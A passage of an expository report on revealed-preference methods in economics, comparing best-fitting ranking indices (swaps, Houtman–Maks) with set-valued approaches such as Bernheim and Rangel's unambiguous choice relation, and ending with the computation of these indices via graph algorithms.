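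However, Houtman–Maks works if the best option under the true ranking is also the most frequent choice from each menu, because no other ranking can then explain more observations. All three families of models have this property, since a better option is at least as likely to be chosen as a worse one on every individual menu. Given enough data, both indices therefore find the true ranking in these models. The swaps index does better when the sample from some menu is small, or when errors are lopsided on individual menus but cancel out across them.

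Indices based on money can fail to identify a person's true preference even with only two options. Suppose x is better and costs half the budget, while y costs 80 percent of it, and the person chooses x 70 percent of the time. Income would have to fall by 50 percent to make x unaffordable and by 20 percent to make y unaffordable. Varian's index is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for ranking x first and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for ranking y first. The lower value is better, so the index selects y. Afriat's index doesn't depend on how often each option is chosen, so it would select y even if the person chose x 99 percent of the time.

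### Deliberate and impulsive choice

The dual-system model of Masatlioglu and Vu, described in the first section, allows errors that do favor particular options. Let d be the probability that the person deliberates, and w(x) the weight of x in impulsive choice, which reflects how salient or familiar x is. The model is then:

probability of choosing x from A = d × [1 if x is the best in A, 0 if not] + (1 − d) × w(x) / (sum of w over A)

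The two systems are consistent if better options always have larger weights. Masatlioglu and Vu proved that the swaps ranking is then unique and equal to the deliberate ranking, however often each menu appears. This follows from Apesteguia and Ballester's theorem, because consistency makes the better of any two options more likely to be chosen from every menu that contains both. The result holds for any positive d, so the swaps index recovers the true ranking even for a person who deliberates only one time in twenty, as long as the two systems are consistent.

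When impulse favors a different ranking, deliberating most of the time may not be enough for the swaps index to recover the true one. In the first section's example where the swaps ranking was wrong, the true ranking is x, y, z, and the impulse weights are 0.25 for x, 0.05 for y and 0.70 for z. One person in that example deliberates 60 percent of the time. From {y,z}, this person chooses y 62.7 percent of the time and z 37.3 percent. From {x,y,z}, the figures are 2 percent for y and 28 percent for z. The two menus are equally common, and adding their percentages puts z ahead of y by 65.3 to 64.7. Deliberation always leads to x on the full menu, so all the evidence about y and z from that menu comes from impulse.

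Houtman–Maks recovers the true ranking in this case. The person takes the truly best option from every menu at least 60 percent of the time, so the true ranking explains the most observations. The same holds for anyone in this model who deliberates more than half the time, provided that every two-option menu appears in the data. The swaps index can therefore pick the wrong ranking even when errors are a minority on every menu, because it needs the better option in each pair to be chosen more often than the worse one across all menus containing both. An analyst who expects people to choose the best option most of the time, but to err toward conspicuous options otherwise, has a reason to prefer Houtman–Maks.

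### Recovering preferences from purchases

Lu and Netzer extended the recovery theorem to shoppers, using the version of the swaps index that measures volume. Their condition has two parts. Where choices are spread over a budget, with probability attached to regions of bundles rather than single bundles, the probability density must never be lower at a better bundle than at a worse one. Any choices that concentrate on single bundles or along a line must be optimal. Both parts apply to every budget separately, which is stricter than the condition for finite menus, where only the total across menus matters.

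The proof relies on the fact that uniformly random purchases fit all preferences equally well. If the density is higher at better bundles, the spread-out choices can be treated as a stack of uniform layers, each covering all the bundles above some level of the true preference. Under any preference, the bundles ranked above a random draw from a layer amount, on average, to at least half the layer's size. Under the true preference they amount to exactly half, because it ranks nothing outside the layer above anything inside. The true preference therefore fits every layer at least as well as any rival, and it fits the concentrated choices perfectly.

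Lu and Netzer then checked which models of shopping behavior meet the condition.

| How the shopper chooses | Condition met? | What the swaps index finds |
|---|---|---|
| The best bundle, or sometimes a random affordable one | Yes | The true preference |
| At random, with better bundles more likely (logit) | Yes | The true preference |
| Under frames that shift the spread-out choices but average out on each budget | A weaker version, which is enough | The true preference |
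| The best bundle, or sometimes a random one on the budget line | No | Too little difference between bundles on the line |
| By a level of risk aversion that varies from one purchase to the next | No | Indifference, or too much risk aversion |
| After costly and incomplete learning about the options | Not always | Possibly a preference for what looked good beforehand |
| A fixed, inferior default most of the time | No | Not the true preference |

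"The true preference" in the table means that no other preference fits better, though others may fit equally well. With a single budget, for example, every preference that ranks the right bundle first fits equally well. For shoppers who choose either the best bundle or a random affordable one, Lu and Netzer prove that the true preference is the only best fit if the data cover all prices and the analyst considers only preferences that are continuous, increasing and strictly in favor of mixtures. The true preference must also satisfy a smoothness condition. The result holds even if the shopper chooses at random 95 percent of the time, because uniform errors do not favor any preference and the other 5 percent of purchases identify the true one.

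If errors fall along the budget line, a seemingly small change to that model, a preference that treats all the bundles on the line as equally good explains every purchase perfectly, while the true preference does not. Such errors are plausible, since a shopper who is only mildly distracted may still spend the whole budget. If all the errors are on the line, analysts can fix the problem by treating the purchase as a choice of how much to buy of one good, with the rest of the money going to the other.

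The fix does not help in an insurance example where a person's risk aversion varies uniformly around its true level. Greater risk aversion leads the person to buy more insurance, but each increase adds less coverage than the last, so the choices bunch at the high-coverage end of their range. Among the utility functions that Lu and Netzer consider, those that fit best are at least as risk-averse as the person ever is, so the index systematically overstates the person's true risk aversion.

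### More data and the same assumption

The theorems so far assume that the analyst knows the exact choice frequencies. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) deals with samples. A person chooses from randomly drawn pairs of options, and the analyst selects the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. For choices from pairs, this preference is the best-fitting one by both indices. As the sample grows, the selected preference converges to the true one if the person chooses the better option of each pair with a probability above one half. The probability can be 51 percent for one pair and 99 percent for another, and the analyst does not need to know how it varies.

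The proof also requires that the draws cover the whole range of options, that ties have zero probability, and that the analyst consider only a restricted set of preferences. Otherwise, a flexible enough preference could fit any finite sample, including its errors. The analyst can infer the wrong preference even when the person makes no errors. Suppose someone always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. A preference that agrees with this above 0.001, but ranks 0 as highly as 1, would explain every choice between numbers above that threshold. With more data, the analyst would have to lower the threshold, but the fitted preference could still rank 0 as highly as 1, however large the sample. The theorem therefore requires a set of candidate preferences with no thick regions of indifference, even in the limit.

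The theorems' only substantive assumption about mistakes is that the person chooses the better option in each pair more than half the time. If the person chooses the worse option more often, a larger sample makes the analyst more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Overlooked options

Limited attention is the leading example. If a person prefers x to y but notices x only 30 percent of the time and always notices y, they choose x 30 percent of the time and y the other 70 percent. Both indices then rank y first, even though the person prefers x.

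The index value does not reveal when the ranking is wrong. It is 0.3 in this example, but if the person noticed x only 5 percent of the time, they would choose y 95 percent of the time and the index would fall to 0.05. The index is therefore lowest here when the person almost never sees the better option, although the usual advice is to trust the ranking more when the index is low.

Apesteguia and Ballester name such models as the main case where the swaps index fails, and suggest handling them with the non-neutral index, which gives each kind of error its own weight. Let v be the weight on choosing y when x is better, and u the weight on choosing x when y is better. Ranking x first then gives a weighted error total of 0.7v, and ranking y first gives 0.3u. The index selects the true order, with x first, only if 0.3u is greater than 0.7v, so u must be more than 7/3 times v. If the person noticed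 x only 5 percent of the time, u would have to be more than 19 times v.

To choose such weights, the analyst has to know how often the person notices each option. Someone who instead sees both options, prefers y and takes x by mistake 30 percent of the time produces the same data, but the corrected index then gives the wrong answer.

An analyst can sometimes learn about attention by varying the menu. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, study a model in which a person notices each option independently, with a fixed probability, and chooses the best one they notice, or nothing if they notice none. Suppose the person prefers x to y but notices x 30 percent of the time and y 90 percent. From {x,y} they choose x 30 percent of the time, y 63 percent and nothing 7 percent. Removing y leaves the choices of x at 30 percent, but removing x raises the choices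 of y to 90 percent. In this model, removing an option makes another be chosen more often only if the removed option is better, so the analyst can infer that the person prefers x even though they choose y more often.

This inference requires data on how often the person chose nothing, and it assumes that the chance of noticing a given option is the same on every menu. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if attention can vary freely from menu to menu, their model fits any data.

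Under limited attention, the best-fitting ranking can also depend on which menus are common. For example, a third option z might be worse than x but better than y, and the person might notice it 80 percent of the time. In 1,000 visits to {x,y}, the person chooses x about 300 times and y 630 times. In 1,000 visits to {x,y,z}, they choose x 300 times, z 560 times and y 126 times, because z takes most of the choices that y would have received. Across both menus, they choose y 756 times and x 600 times. If they visit the larger menu 2,000 times instead, they choose x 900 times and y 882 times. The swaps index then ranks x above y instead of below it, even though the person's preferences and attention haven't changed.

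### Frames that push choices one way

A frame is a feature of how options are presented that can change which one a person chooses without changing the options themselves. Examples are defaults, list order and prominent displays. Any frame that moves most choices toward a worse option has the same effect as poor visibility. If a person keeps an inferior default 70 percent of the time, the swaps ranking puts the default first, regardless of why they keep it.

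Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of customers deciding whether a company may use their data. Suppose 40 percent agree when they have to opt in and 65 percent agree when they have to opt out. An analyst who pools the choices from both versions will rank sharing above privacy if more than 40 percent of the customers faced the opt-out version, and privacy above sharing otherwise. The company therefore determines the ranking by choosing which version customers see. Preference labels for AI systems can have the same problem, as a later section explains.

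Showing each frame equally often helps if the frames' effects cancel out, but they may not. Goldin and Reck show that most people can prefer one option while most choose the other under every frame the analyst observes. Suppose 30 people out of 100 prefer privacy and always choose it. Of the 70 who prefer sharing, 10 always agree to share, 30 agree only when they have to opt in, and 30 agree only when they have to opt out. Under either frame, 40 people agree and 60 refuse, although 70 would rather share. This cannot happen if the frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction and those people's preferences are split in the same proportions as everyone else's.

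### What choices cannot test

The recovery theorems show that the best-fitting ranking is the true one if the errors meet a certain condition. The condition refers to the true ranking, which the analyst does not observe. The data can rule out the condition only when the pairwise totals form a cycle, because then no ranking satisfies it. If the totals form a ranking, that ranking satisfies the condition whether or not it is the person's own. For example, the person who overlooks x produces data that are perfectly monotone for the ranking that puts y first.

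Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) state in *Revealed Attentional Interference* that, without some restriction on attention, any choice frequencies are compatible with every ranking, including rankings under which most of the choices are mistakes. Suppose that on each occasion the person notices only one option, and notices each option exactly as often as they choose it. They then always choose the best option they notice, whatever the ranking, so every ranking fits the data perfectly.

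This extreme story is rarely believable, and modest outside evidence can rule it out. Cheung and colleagues show that an analyst who also knows which options were displayed, and how often, can put limits on how much the displays influenced attention. Suppose customers would take a product if they noticed it. If a store often promotes the product and they rarely take it, the promotion cannot have caught their attention often. In the simulations, adding a restriction on how attention varies between menus rules out many incorrect rankings, even with limited data.

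A similar gap affects random-utility models, where the errors are in the person's valuations. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that choosing x more than half the time does not show that x has the higher utility unless the analyst assumes something about the distribution of the errors. Suppose y is better than x by 1 on average. The error favors x by 2 on 80 percent of occasions and favors y by 8 on the other 20 percent, so it averages zero. The person then chooses x 80 percent of the time, each time by a margin of 1. Apesteguia and Ballester exclude such cases by assuming that the errors of different options are independent and have the same distribution, which makes the difference between any two errors symmetric.

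Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace that assumption with data on how long each choice takes. People usually decide faster when the difference in value is larger. In the example, the rare choices of y would be fast and the frequent choices of x slow. Under the proposed test, the analyst concludes that x is at least as good as y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x within the limit at least as often as y. This condition fails at short limits in the example, so the analyst draws no conclusion rather than a false one.

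Response times do not solve the problem of attention, though. If the person who overlooks x takes as long to choose x as to choose y, choices of y outnumber choices of x at every time limit, so the test also ranks y first.

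## One ranking or a set of rankings

A best-fitting ranking orders every pair of options, including pairs on which the person's choices split almost evenly. Some economists prefer instead to report every ranking compatible with the data, or only the comparisons those rankings share. This approach is called set-valued identification.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008) made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Their unambiguous choice relation ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. It covers choices made under every frame except any the analyst has a reason to exclude.

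In the first section's example of one hundred choices, the person never chose z when x was available, so x ranks above z. The relation leaves x and y unranked because the person chose x 50 times when y was available and y 10 times when x was available. It also leaves y and z unranked because the person chose each of them when the other was available. Three of the six rankings put x above z and so remain possible: x, y, z (the swaps ranking); x, z, y (the Houtman–Maks ranking); and y, x, z, which 61 of the 100 choices contradict.

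The relation is usually incomplete because one choice in each direction leaves a pair unranked, no matter how many of the other choices favor one option.

### Why the comparisons cannot form a cycle

The relation cannot put x above y, y above z and z above x. If it did, the person could never choose anything from {x,y,z}, because for each option the menu would hold another that rules it out, but people always choose something. The same argument applies to longer cycles if the data include the menu of exactly the options in the cycle.

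Without that menu, cycles can occur. The report's opening example, with x chosen over y, y over z and z over x, has only two-option menus, so the unambiguous choice relation has the same cycle. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied the relation to ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households. Such records never cover every possible menu, and the relation contained a cycle for 19 percent of the households.

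The relation need not be transitive, even when the data include every menu. Carla, from the example of friends choosing beers, chose x from {x,y,z} and from {x,y}, y from {y,z}, and z from {x,z}. The relation ranks x above y and y above z but leaves x and z unranked, because she chose each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel use the same pattern of choices as an example and argue that the absence of cycles is enough for judging welfare, since it guarantees that every finite menu has at least one option with no other option in the menu ranked above it.

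They also argue that the relation never overrules a choice. If the person chose y from a menu, nothing else on that menu ranks above y. Of all the relations with this property, the unambiguous choice relation makes the most comparisons. Any other relation that put x above y where this one does not would overrule a choice, because the person must have chosen y from some menu containing x. By contrast, a best-fitting ranking must overrule some choices whenever the data are inconsistent. The swaps ranking in the example overrules 21 of the 100 choices.

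### A best-fitting ranking outside the set

In that example, both best-fitting rankings agree with the unambiguous choice relation. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example where the swaps ranking does not. The previous section used a version of their example, in which the person chose x from {x,y} in 40 percent of the observations, y from {y,z} in 40 percent, y from {x,y,z} in 10 percent and z from {x,z} in 10 percent. The table shows how often the person chose each option of a pair when both were available.

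| Pair | Direct choices (percent) | Swaps ranking | Unambiguous choice relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x 40, y 10 | x above y | Unranked |
| y and z | y 50, z 0 | y above z | y above z |
| x and z | x 0, z 10 | x above z | z above x |

The ranking x, y, z requires 0.10 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.20 swaps per observation. The next best ranking is y, z, x, which requires 0.40 because it contradicts all the choices of x from {x,y}. The Houtman–Maks index gives the same two values and also selects x, y, z. If each of the two rare observations has a share α instead of 10 percent, the ranking x, y, z remains the best fit as long as α is below 1/6.

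The unambiguous choice relation puts y above z and z above x. Only the ranking y, z, x agrees with both comparisons, so the supposedly cautious method leaves a single ranking here, and it contradicts twice as many choices as the best-fitting ranking does. Bernheim and Rangel would not infer that y is above x, since their relation need not be transitive, but an analyst who believes that the person has a ranking would have to infer it.

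The two methods rank x and z differently because they make different assumptions. The swaps ranking assumes that the person has one transitive ranking, since only then do choices of x over y and of y over z provide evidence about x and z. It also assumes that common choices are more trustworthy than rare ones. The unambiguous choice relation uses only occasions when the person chose x or z with both available, and it ranks one above the other on the basis of even a few such choices if they all agree.

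The recovery theorem in the previous section cannot be used to choose between them, because the pairwise totals form a cycle. The number of observations would help, but neither method uses it. If the person made ten choices in all, the 10 percent is a single choice of z from {x,z}, which could easily be a slip. If they made a thousand, they chose from {x,z} a hundred times and took z every time. Random slips could hardly produce that, so the person must have had a steady reason to take z, such as a preference for it or a display that always favored it.

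This kind of conflict can arise only for pairs that the person seldom chose between. If the relation puts z above x and the best-fitting ranking puts x above z, every observation in which the person chose x or z with both available counts as an error. Under either index, the minimum is therefore at least the share of such observations. Here the minimum is 0.20 and that share is 0.10. If the share is larger than the minimum for every pair, the best-fitting ranking must agree with the unambiguous choice relation.

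### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposed another cautious method. It starts from a record of which options the person revealed to be at least as good as which others, with ties allowed and cycles possible. The transitive core then puts x at or above y only if x does at least as well as y in every comparison with other options. Formally, for every option w:

- if w is at least as good as x, then w is at least as good as y;
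- if y is at least as good as w, then x is at least as good as w.

Nishimura proved that the core is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. One of them, prudence, allows the rule to put x at or above y only if the person's choices revealed x to be at least as good as y. Another requires the rule to keep any revealed preference that is not part of a cycle. The core is always transitive, but it leaves options unranked when the evidence about them conflicts.

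Apesteguia and Ballester apply the core to their example by treating an option as at least as good as another if the person ever chose it with the other available. Then x and y are tied, y is better than z, and z is better than x. The core breaks the tie in favor of y, because y is better than z and x is worse than z. It ranks no other pair. For example, it cannot rank y above z, because x is as good as y but not as good as z.

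All three methods therefore give different answers on the same data. The core ranks only y above x, which goes against 40 of the 50 direct choices between them, because the method treats a 40 to 10 split as a tie. The core's ranking also depends on how the analyst defines the revealed comparisons. With only the choices from two-option menus, the data form a cycle and the core ranks nothing. Bouacida and Martin use a version that drops every pair with choices in both directions instead of treating it as a tie, and this version also ranks nothing here.

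The version with ties does much better on the hundred choices. There x ties with y, y ties with z, and x is better than z. The core puts y in the middle, which gives x, y, z, the same as the swaps ranking, without counting how often the person chose anything. This inference makes sense if the person has trouble telling apart options of similar value, because y could then easily tie with both x and z if its value lies between theirs.

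### Getting a set from an index

An analyst can also use an index to produce a set of rankings, most simply by reporting every ranking that attains the minimum. Houtman and Maks similarly looked for all the smallest sets of purchases to delete, using an algorithm described in the next section.

Ana, another of the friends choosing beers, took x from {x,y,z} and {x,y}, and z from {y,z} and {x,z}. Under both indices, the ranking x, z, y fits her choices as well as the ranking z, x, y. The two rankings agree that y is worst and differ only on x and z. The unambiguous choice relation also places y below both x and z and leaves x and z unranked. For the three-choice cycle in the first section, the three best-fitting rankings have no comparison in common, so the analyst would have none to report.

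The set of exactly tied rankings is less useful with more data. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that almost every table of frequencies has only one swaps ranking, because a tie requires two totals to be exactly equal. If the best ranking needs thousands of swaps, a ranking that needs one more is excluded from the set, although it fits almost as well.

A tolerance solves this problem by including every ranking whose total is close enough to the minimum. In the example of one hundred choices, the table shows how many extra swaps it takes to reverse each comparison in the swaps ranking.

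| Comparison | Best ranking that reverses it | Extra swaps |
|---|---|---|
| y above z | x, z, y | 8 |
| x above y | y, x, z | 40 |
| x above z | z, x, y | 58 |

With a tolerance of less than 8 swaps, the analyst can report all three comparisons. From 8 up to 40, the analyst can report that x is best but not how y and z compare. From 40 up to 58, the analyst can report only that x is above z, as under the unambiguous choice relation. The tolerance at which a comparison is lost shows how strong the evidence for it is, while the unambiguous choice relation treats the 50-to-10 split between x and y the same as the 19-to-11 split between y and z.

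Choosing the tolerance is difficult because it requires some assumption about errors. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, point to a tradition in voting theory, dating from Condorcet in 1785, of looking for the ranking most likely to have produced the data. Suppose all the choices are from two-option menus and each is independently wrong with probability e. A ranking that contradicts d more choices than another then makes the data less likely by a factor of ((1 − e)/e)^d. If e is 0.4, a ranking that contradicts two more choices makes the data 2.25 times less likely, so it remains a serious candidate. One that contradicts eight more makes the data about 26 times less likely.

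### The robust preference relation

Purchase data require a different approach because, as the first section explained, a best-fitting utility function may not exist. Chen and colleagues prove that none exists under the swaps index whenever purchases violate GARP. An analyst then cannot report what all the best-fitting functions agree on, because it would be trivially true of any two bundles both that they all rank the first above the second and that they all rank the second above the first.

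Their solution is the robust preference relation. A bundle q is robustly preferred to q′ if there is some utility function V such that

U(q) ≥ U(q′) for every utility function U that fits the data at least as well as V.

V is a cutoff, and all functions that fit at least as well as V must agree. If best-fitting functions exist, V can be one of them, and the definition then requires all the best-fitting functions to agree. If none exists, the definition requires all functions that fit well enough to agree. When q is not robustly preferred to q′, some functions that come arbitrarily close to the minimum rank q′ strictly above q.

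For example, the shopper in the first section bought (4,4) at prices of 2 and 1, then (2,5) at prices of 1 and 2. Any increasing utility function that ranks (2,5) at least as high as (4,4) must also rank every bundle with more of both goods than (2,5) above (4,4). In the first budget, the affordable bundles of this kind form a triangle with sides of 1.5 and 3 and an area of 2.25, so the function's swaps total is at least 2.25. Every increasing function with a smaller total must therefore rank (4,4) above (2,5). Such functions exist because totals can be arbitrarily close to zero, so (4,4) is robustly preferred to (2,5).

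The relation is transitive and always ranks more of every good above less, but it depends on how the analyst measures fit. Chen and colleagues compare three measures for a shopper like this one, adding a third bundle such as (3,6), which costs the same as (4,4) at the first prices. All three measures rank (3,6) above (2,5) because it contains more of both goods. With Afriat's index, (4,4) is also robustly preferred to (2,5). With a least-squares measure, which is based on how far the purchased bundles would have to move to become consistent, (3,6) is instead robustly preferred to (4,4). With Houtman–Maks, neither of these additional comparisons holds, because the analyst can discard either purchase.

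The word "robust" can mislead, because the relation protects against the lack of a best-fitting ranking, not against errors in the data. With a finite list of options, a best-fitting ranking always exists, and the cutoff can be set at its index value. In the example of one hundred choices, the relation therefore gives the full ranking x, y, z, including the weakly supported comparison of y with z, so an analyst worried about errors still needs a tolerance.

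### What one stray choice can do

Rubinstein and Salant object that the unambiguous choice relation is typically coarse and becomes coarser as the data grow. If someone who prefers x to y takes y by mistake 1 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that x still ranks above y after 100 direct choices is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. After 500 choices it is below 1 percent. With errors like these, the swaps index, by contrast, becomes more likely to find the true order as the sample grows.

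Asking the person which of two conflicting choices they stand by does not resolve the conflict. Bernheim and Rangel point out that the answer is itself a choice made at a particular moment. Adding it to the data can remove comparisons but cannot restore one that earlier choices have ruled out. The answer could settle the conflict only if the analyst gave it priority over the original choices, and Bernheim and Rangel see no basis for that in the choices themselves.

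They do prove that the relation remains informative when errors are small, meaning that the person always chooses an option close to the best available. In that case, only options of nearly equal value stay unranked. But the result does not cover someone who usually chooses perfectly and occasionally makes a large mistake, which is the case where a stray choice does the most damage.

For such mistakes, Bernheim and Rangel propose using outside evidence to identify and exclude choices that the person made while misperceiving the menu. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road. Stepping out does not show that these pedestrians want to be hit by a car, because they plainly did not notice the traffic.

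In the example of one hundred choices, suppose the analyst learns that x was hidden on the ten occasions when the person took y from {x,y,z}. If the analyst deletes those choices, the unambiguous choice relation puts x above both y and z, and leaves only y and z unranked. The swaps ranking changes to x, z, y, because the remaining data have 11 choices of z over y and 9 of y over z. The analyst could instead treat the ten choices as choices from {y,z}, the menu the person saw. Then there are 19 choices of y over z and 11 of z over y, and the swaps ranking stays at x, y, z. Bernheim and Rangel mention this second approach but doubt that anyone understands people's perceptions well enough to use it in most cases.

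They also considered following the person's usual choice and ignoring the exceptions, which is close to what a best-fitting ranking does. They raised two problems with this. There are several ways to count what is usual. An analyst could count the kinds of situation in which the person chooses x, or how often the person meets each kind, and the two counts can favor different options. In the previous section's swaps index example, the ranking of x and y depended on how often a person with limited attention faced the larger menu.

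The other problem is that people may make their best choices under rare conditions. Someone might understand a set of insurance plans only when an adviser lays them out in a particular way, and that may happen once in ten choices. The swaps ranking would follow the other nine. This is a serious objection to trusting frequencies alone, but the unambiguous choice relation does not follow the informed choice either, because it leaves the plans unranked until the analyst excludes the uninformed choices.

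How much an incomplete relation matters depends on where the gaps are. Bouacida and Martin describe two consumers who each choose inconsistently between B1 and B2. One always prefers A to both, so an adviser can still recommend A from the full menu. The other prefers both to A, so the adviser cannot narrow the recommendation to one option. Gaps of the second kind were uncommon in their data, which came from the grocery purchases and an experiment in which 102 students chose among payment plans. Among people with inconsistent choices, the relation left about 1.3 options per menu on average in both data sets. The transitive core left 1.4 in the experiment and 1.6 in the grocery data.

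These figures show that the relation can give fairly precise advice, but not that the advice is right. They also depend on how many choices were recorded. If the students had faced the same menus more often, the relation could have lost comparisons but not gained any.

### What the index value leaves out

Apesteguia and Ballester respond to the charge of overconfidence by saying that the index value indicates how far to trust the swaps ranking. When the value is high, they suggest focusing on groups of options where the inconsistencies are milder, or adopting a specific model of how the person chooses.

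But the value pools all the comparisons, so two very different records can have the same value. Suppose two people each make 100 choices from every two-option menu.

| Menu | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| {x,y} | x 84, y 16 | x 100, y 0 |
| {x,z} | x 84, z 16 | x 100, z 0 |
| {y,z} | y 84, z 16 | y 52, z 48 |

Each person's choices require 48 swaps in 300 observations, so both people have a swaps index of 0.16 and the best-fitting ranking x, y, z. Houtman–Maks gives the same results. But the first person's choices support the ranking equally strongly for every pair, while all of the second person's inconsistency concerns y and z. Changing three of the second person's choices from y to z would have reversed the order of y and z, while the same reversal for the first person would have taken 35 changes.

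For the second person, the unambiguous choice relation ranks x above y and z but leaves y and z unranked against each other, correctly showing that this comparison is weakly supported. For the first person, it ranks nothing, although every comparison has 84 percent support. Neither method alone describes both people well, but measuring how much worse the fit becomes when each comparison is reversed does. An analyst who has calculated the swaps index already has the pairwise totals needed for this.

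The index does limit how weak the evidence for any one comparison can be. The choices that contradict a single comparison cannot outnumber the total number of errors, so with 48 errors and 100 choices from each menu, most choices from every pair must agree with the ranking. This limit is useful when the index is low and the person chose often between all the options. It does not rule out errors that consistently favor one option, which can make the index low and the ranking wrong, as the previous section showed.

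### Criticism of both approaches

Rubinstein and Salant argue that an analyst cannot draw meaningful conclusions about welfare without assuming something about how preferences turn into behavior. They call both the unambiguous choice relation and Apesteguia and Ballester's method "model-free". They instead start from a conjecture about people's mistakes and find every true ranking that could have led to the observed behavior.

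In one of their examples, a person ranks three political parties, Left, Center and Right, on two occasions. The first ranking is Left, Center, Right and the second is Center, Right, Left. The rankings agree only that Center is above Right, which leaves three possible orders. If each ranking is treated as one choice from every pair of parties, these three orders also tie for best fit. But if the person makes only small mistakes, which can only reverse parties that are next to each other in the true ranking, then the true ranking must be Center, Left, Right. A single reversal turns it into either reported ranking.

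A conjecture about mistakes can even overturn a unanimous comparison. Suppose someone ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another. Both reports put b above a. The observer assumes that when the person reverses two options, they reverse the whole part of the true ranking that runs from one to the other. If the true ranking were c, b, a, d, then the second report, which reverses b and d, should also reverse b and a, but it keeps b above a. Rubinstein and Salant show that every true ranking with b above a fails in a similar way. Only c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c are consistent with both reports, and both put a above b.

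Looking for the best-fitting ranking gives the same answer here as unanimity. The two reports disagree about every pair except a and b, so the 12 rankings with b above a all tie for the best fit. If the conjecture about mistakes is right, the example therefore counts equally against both methods.

The observer can partly test such a conjecture. If the person had ranked the parties as Left, Center, Right and then as Right, Center, Left, small mistakes could not have produced both answers from any one true ranking, and the observer would have had to reject the conjecture. But data that fit a conjecture do not prove it, and when several conjectures fit, the observer has to keep every ranking that any of them allows.

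A model of mistakes does not guarantee a complete ranking either. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) summarizes a 2012 model by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay of people who do not notice every option. In this model, an analyst who uses the unambiguous choice relation can infer a preference opposite to the true one. The inferences the model does support may also leave options unranked, even when the analyst observes choices from many menus.

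Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by the choices themselves and do not assume that any ranking lies behind them, so they would not judge their relation against a true ranking. On their view, an incomplete relation correctly describes a person whose choices conflict, and a best-fitting ranking adds comparisons the person never settled. An analyst who believes the person does have a ranking would see the unranked pairs as gaps in the evidence, which frequencies or a model of mistakes may help to fill.

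## What computation shows about finding the best-fitting ranking

With three options, an analyst can find the best-fitting ranking by checking all six. Ten options have 3,628,800 rankings, and twenty have more than 2 × 10^18. The number of possibilities also grows quickly with the length of a purchase record. If a record has 50 purchases and at least nine must be deleted to make it consistent, a program that first tries every smaller deletion has to test more than 655 million subsets, as Dean and Martin (2009) point out in *How Consistent are your Choice Data?* Both indices are hard to compute in the worst case, but solvers find the exact answer for most records of ordinary size, and they are fastest when the choices are nearly consistent.

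### Purchases as a graph

Houtman and Maks represented a shopper's record as a directed graph, in which each purchase is a point, or node. An arrow runs from one purchase to another if the shopper could have afforded the second when buying the first, so each arrow is a revealed preference. A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point is a contradiction.

Deleting a purchase removes its node and every arrow into or out of it. The Houtman–Maks index is therefore the size of the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves no cycle, divided by the number of purchases. Computer scientists call such a set a minimum feedback node set.

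This graph tests the strong axiom. To test GARP, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues give each arrow a length equal to the cost of the other bundle minus what the shopper spent (*Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*). The length is zero if the two bundles cost the same and negative if the other bundle was cheaper. A cycle violates GARP only if its total length is negative, so a cycle made up entirely of ties does not violate it.

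The table below describes a record of five purchases.

| Purchase | Other bundles the shopper could have afforded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 5 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 4 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 |

Five goods are enough to produce this pattern. In purchase k, the shopper spends 1 on one unit of good k. The goods listed in that purchase's row cost 0.5 per unit, and the remaining goods cost 2. The graph has three cycles: 1→5→1, 2→3→2 and 1→3→4→1.

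### Removing or absorbing a purchase

The 1985 algorithm picks a purchase and splits the problem into two cases, one where it deletes the purchase and one where it keeps it. To keep a purchase, the program "absorbs" its node by linking every node that points to it directly to every node it points to, then removing it from the graph. Any cycle through the purchase becomes a shorter cycle. If a node ends up with an arrow to itself, it forms a cycle with purchases already kept, so it has to be deleted. The program ignores nodes that are not in any cycle.

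For the five purchases, the search starts with purchase 1 and goes as follows.

1. Delete purchase 1. Only the cycle between 2 and 3 remains. Deleting 2 breaks it, which gives the repair {1,2}. Absorbing 2 instead gives 3 an arrow to itself, so 3 has to go, which gives {1,3}.
2. Keep purchase 1 and absorb it. Arrows ran into it from 4 and 5, and out of it to 3 and 5, so the new arrows are 4→3, 4→5, 5→3 and 5→5. Purchase 5 now points to itself and has to go. Two cycles remain, one between 2 and 3 and one between 3 and 4.
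3. Continuing from step 2, delete purchase 2 as well. This makes two deletions, and the cycle between 3 and 4 is still there, so any repair found this way would need at least three. The program already has repairs of two, so it abandons this branch.
4. Continuing from step 2, absorb purchase 2 instead. Purchase 3 now points to itself and has to go, which also breaks its cycle with 4. The repair is {3,5}.

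The smallest repairs remove purchases {1,2}, {1,3} or {3,5}, so the index is 2/5. As with tied rankings in the previous section, the analyst can rely only on what all three repairs share, which is that they keep purchase 4.

This type of search is called branch and bound because it splits the problem into branches and drops those that cannot beat the best solution found so far. It saves a lot of work on some records, but in the worst case each additional purchase doubles the number of branches.

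### Swaps and the linear ordering problem

Because the swaps total is a sum over pairs of options, a program needs only one number for each ordered pair. The table below gives these numbers for the example of one hundred choices. Each entry is the number of times the person chose the row's option when the column's option was available.

| Chosen | x available | y available | z available |
|---|---|---|---|
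| x | – | 50 | 50 |
| y | 10 | – | 19 |
| z | 0 | 11 | – |

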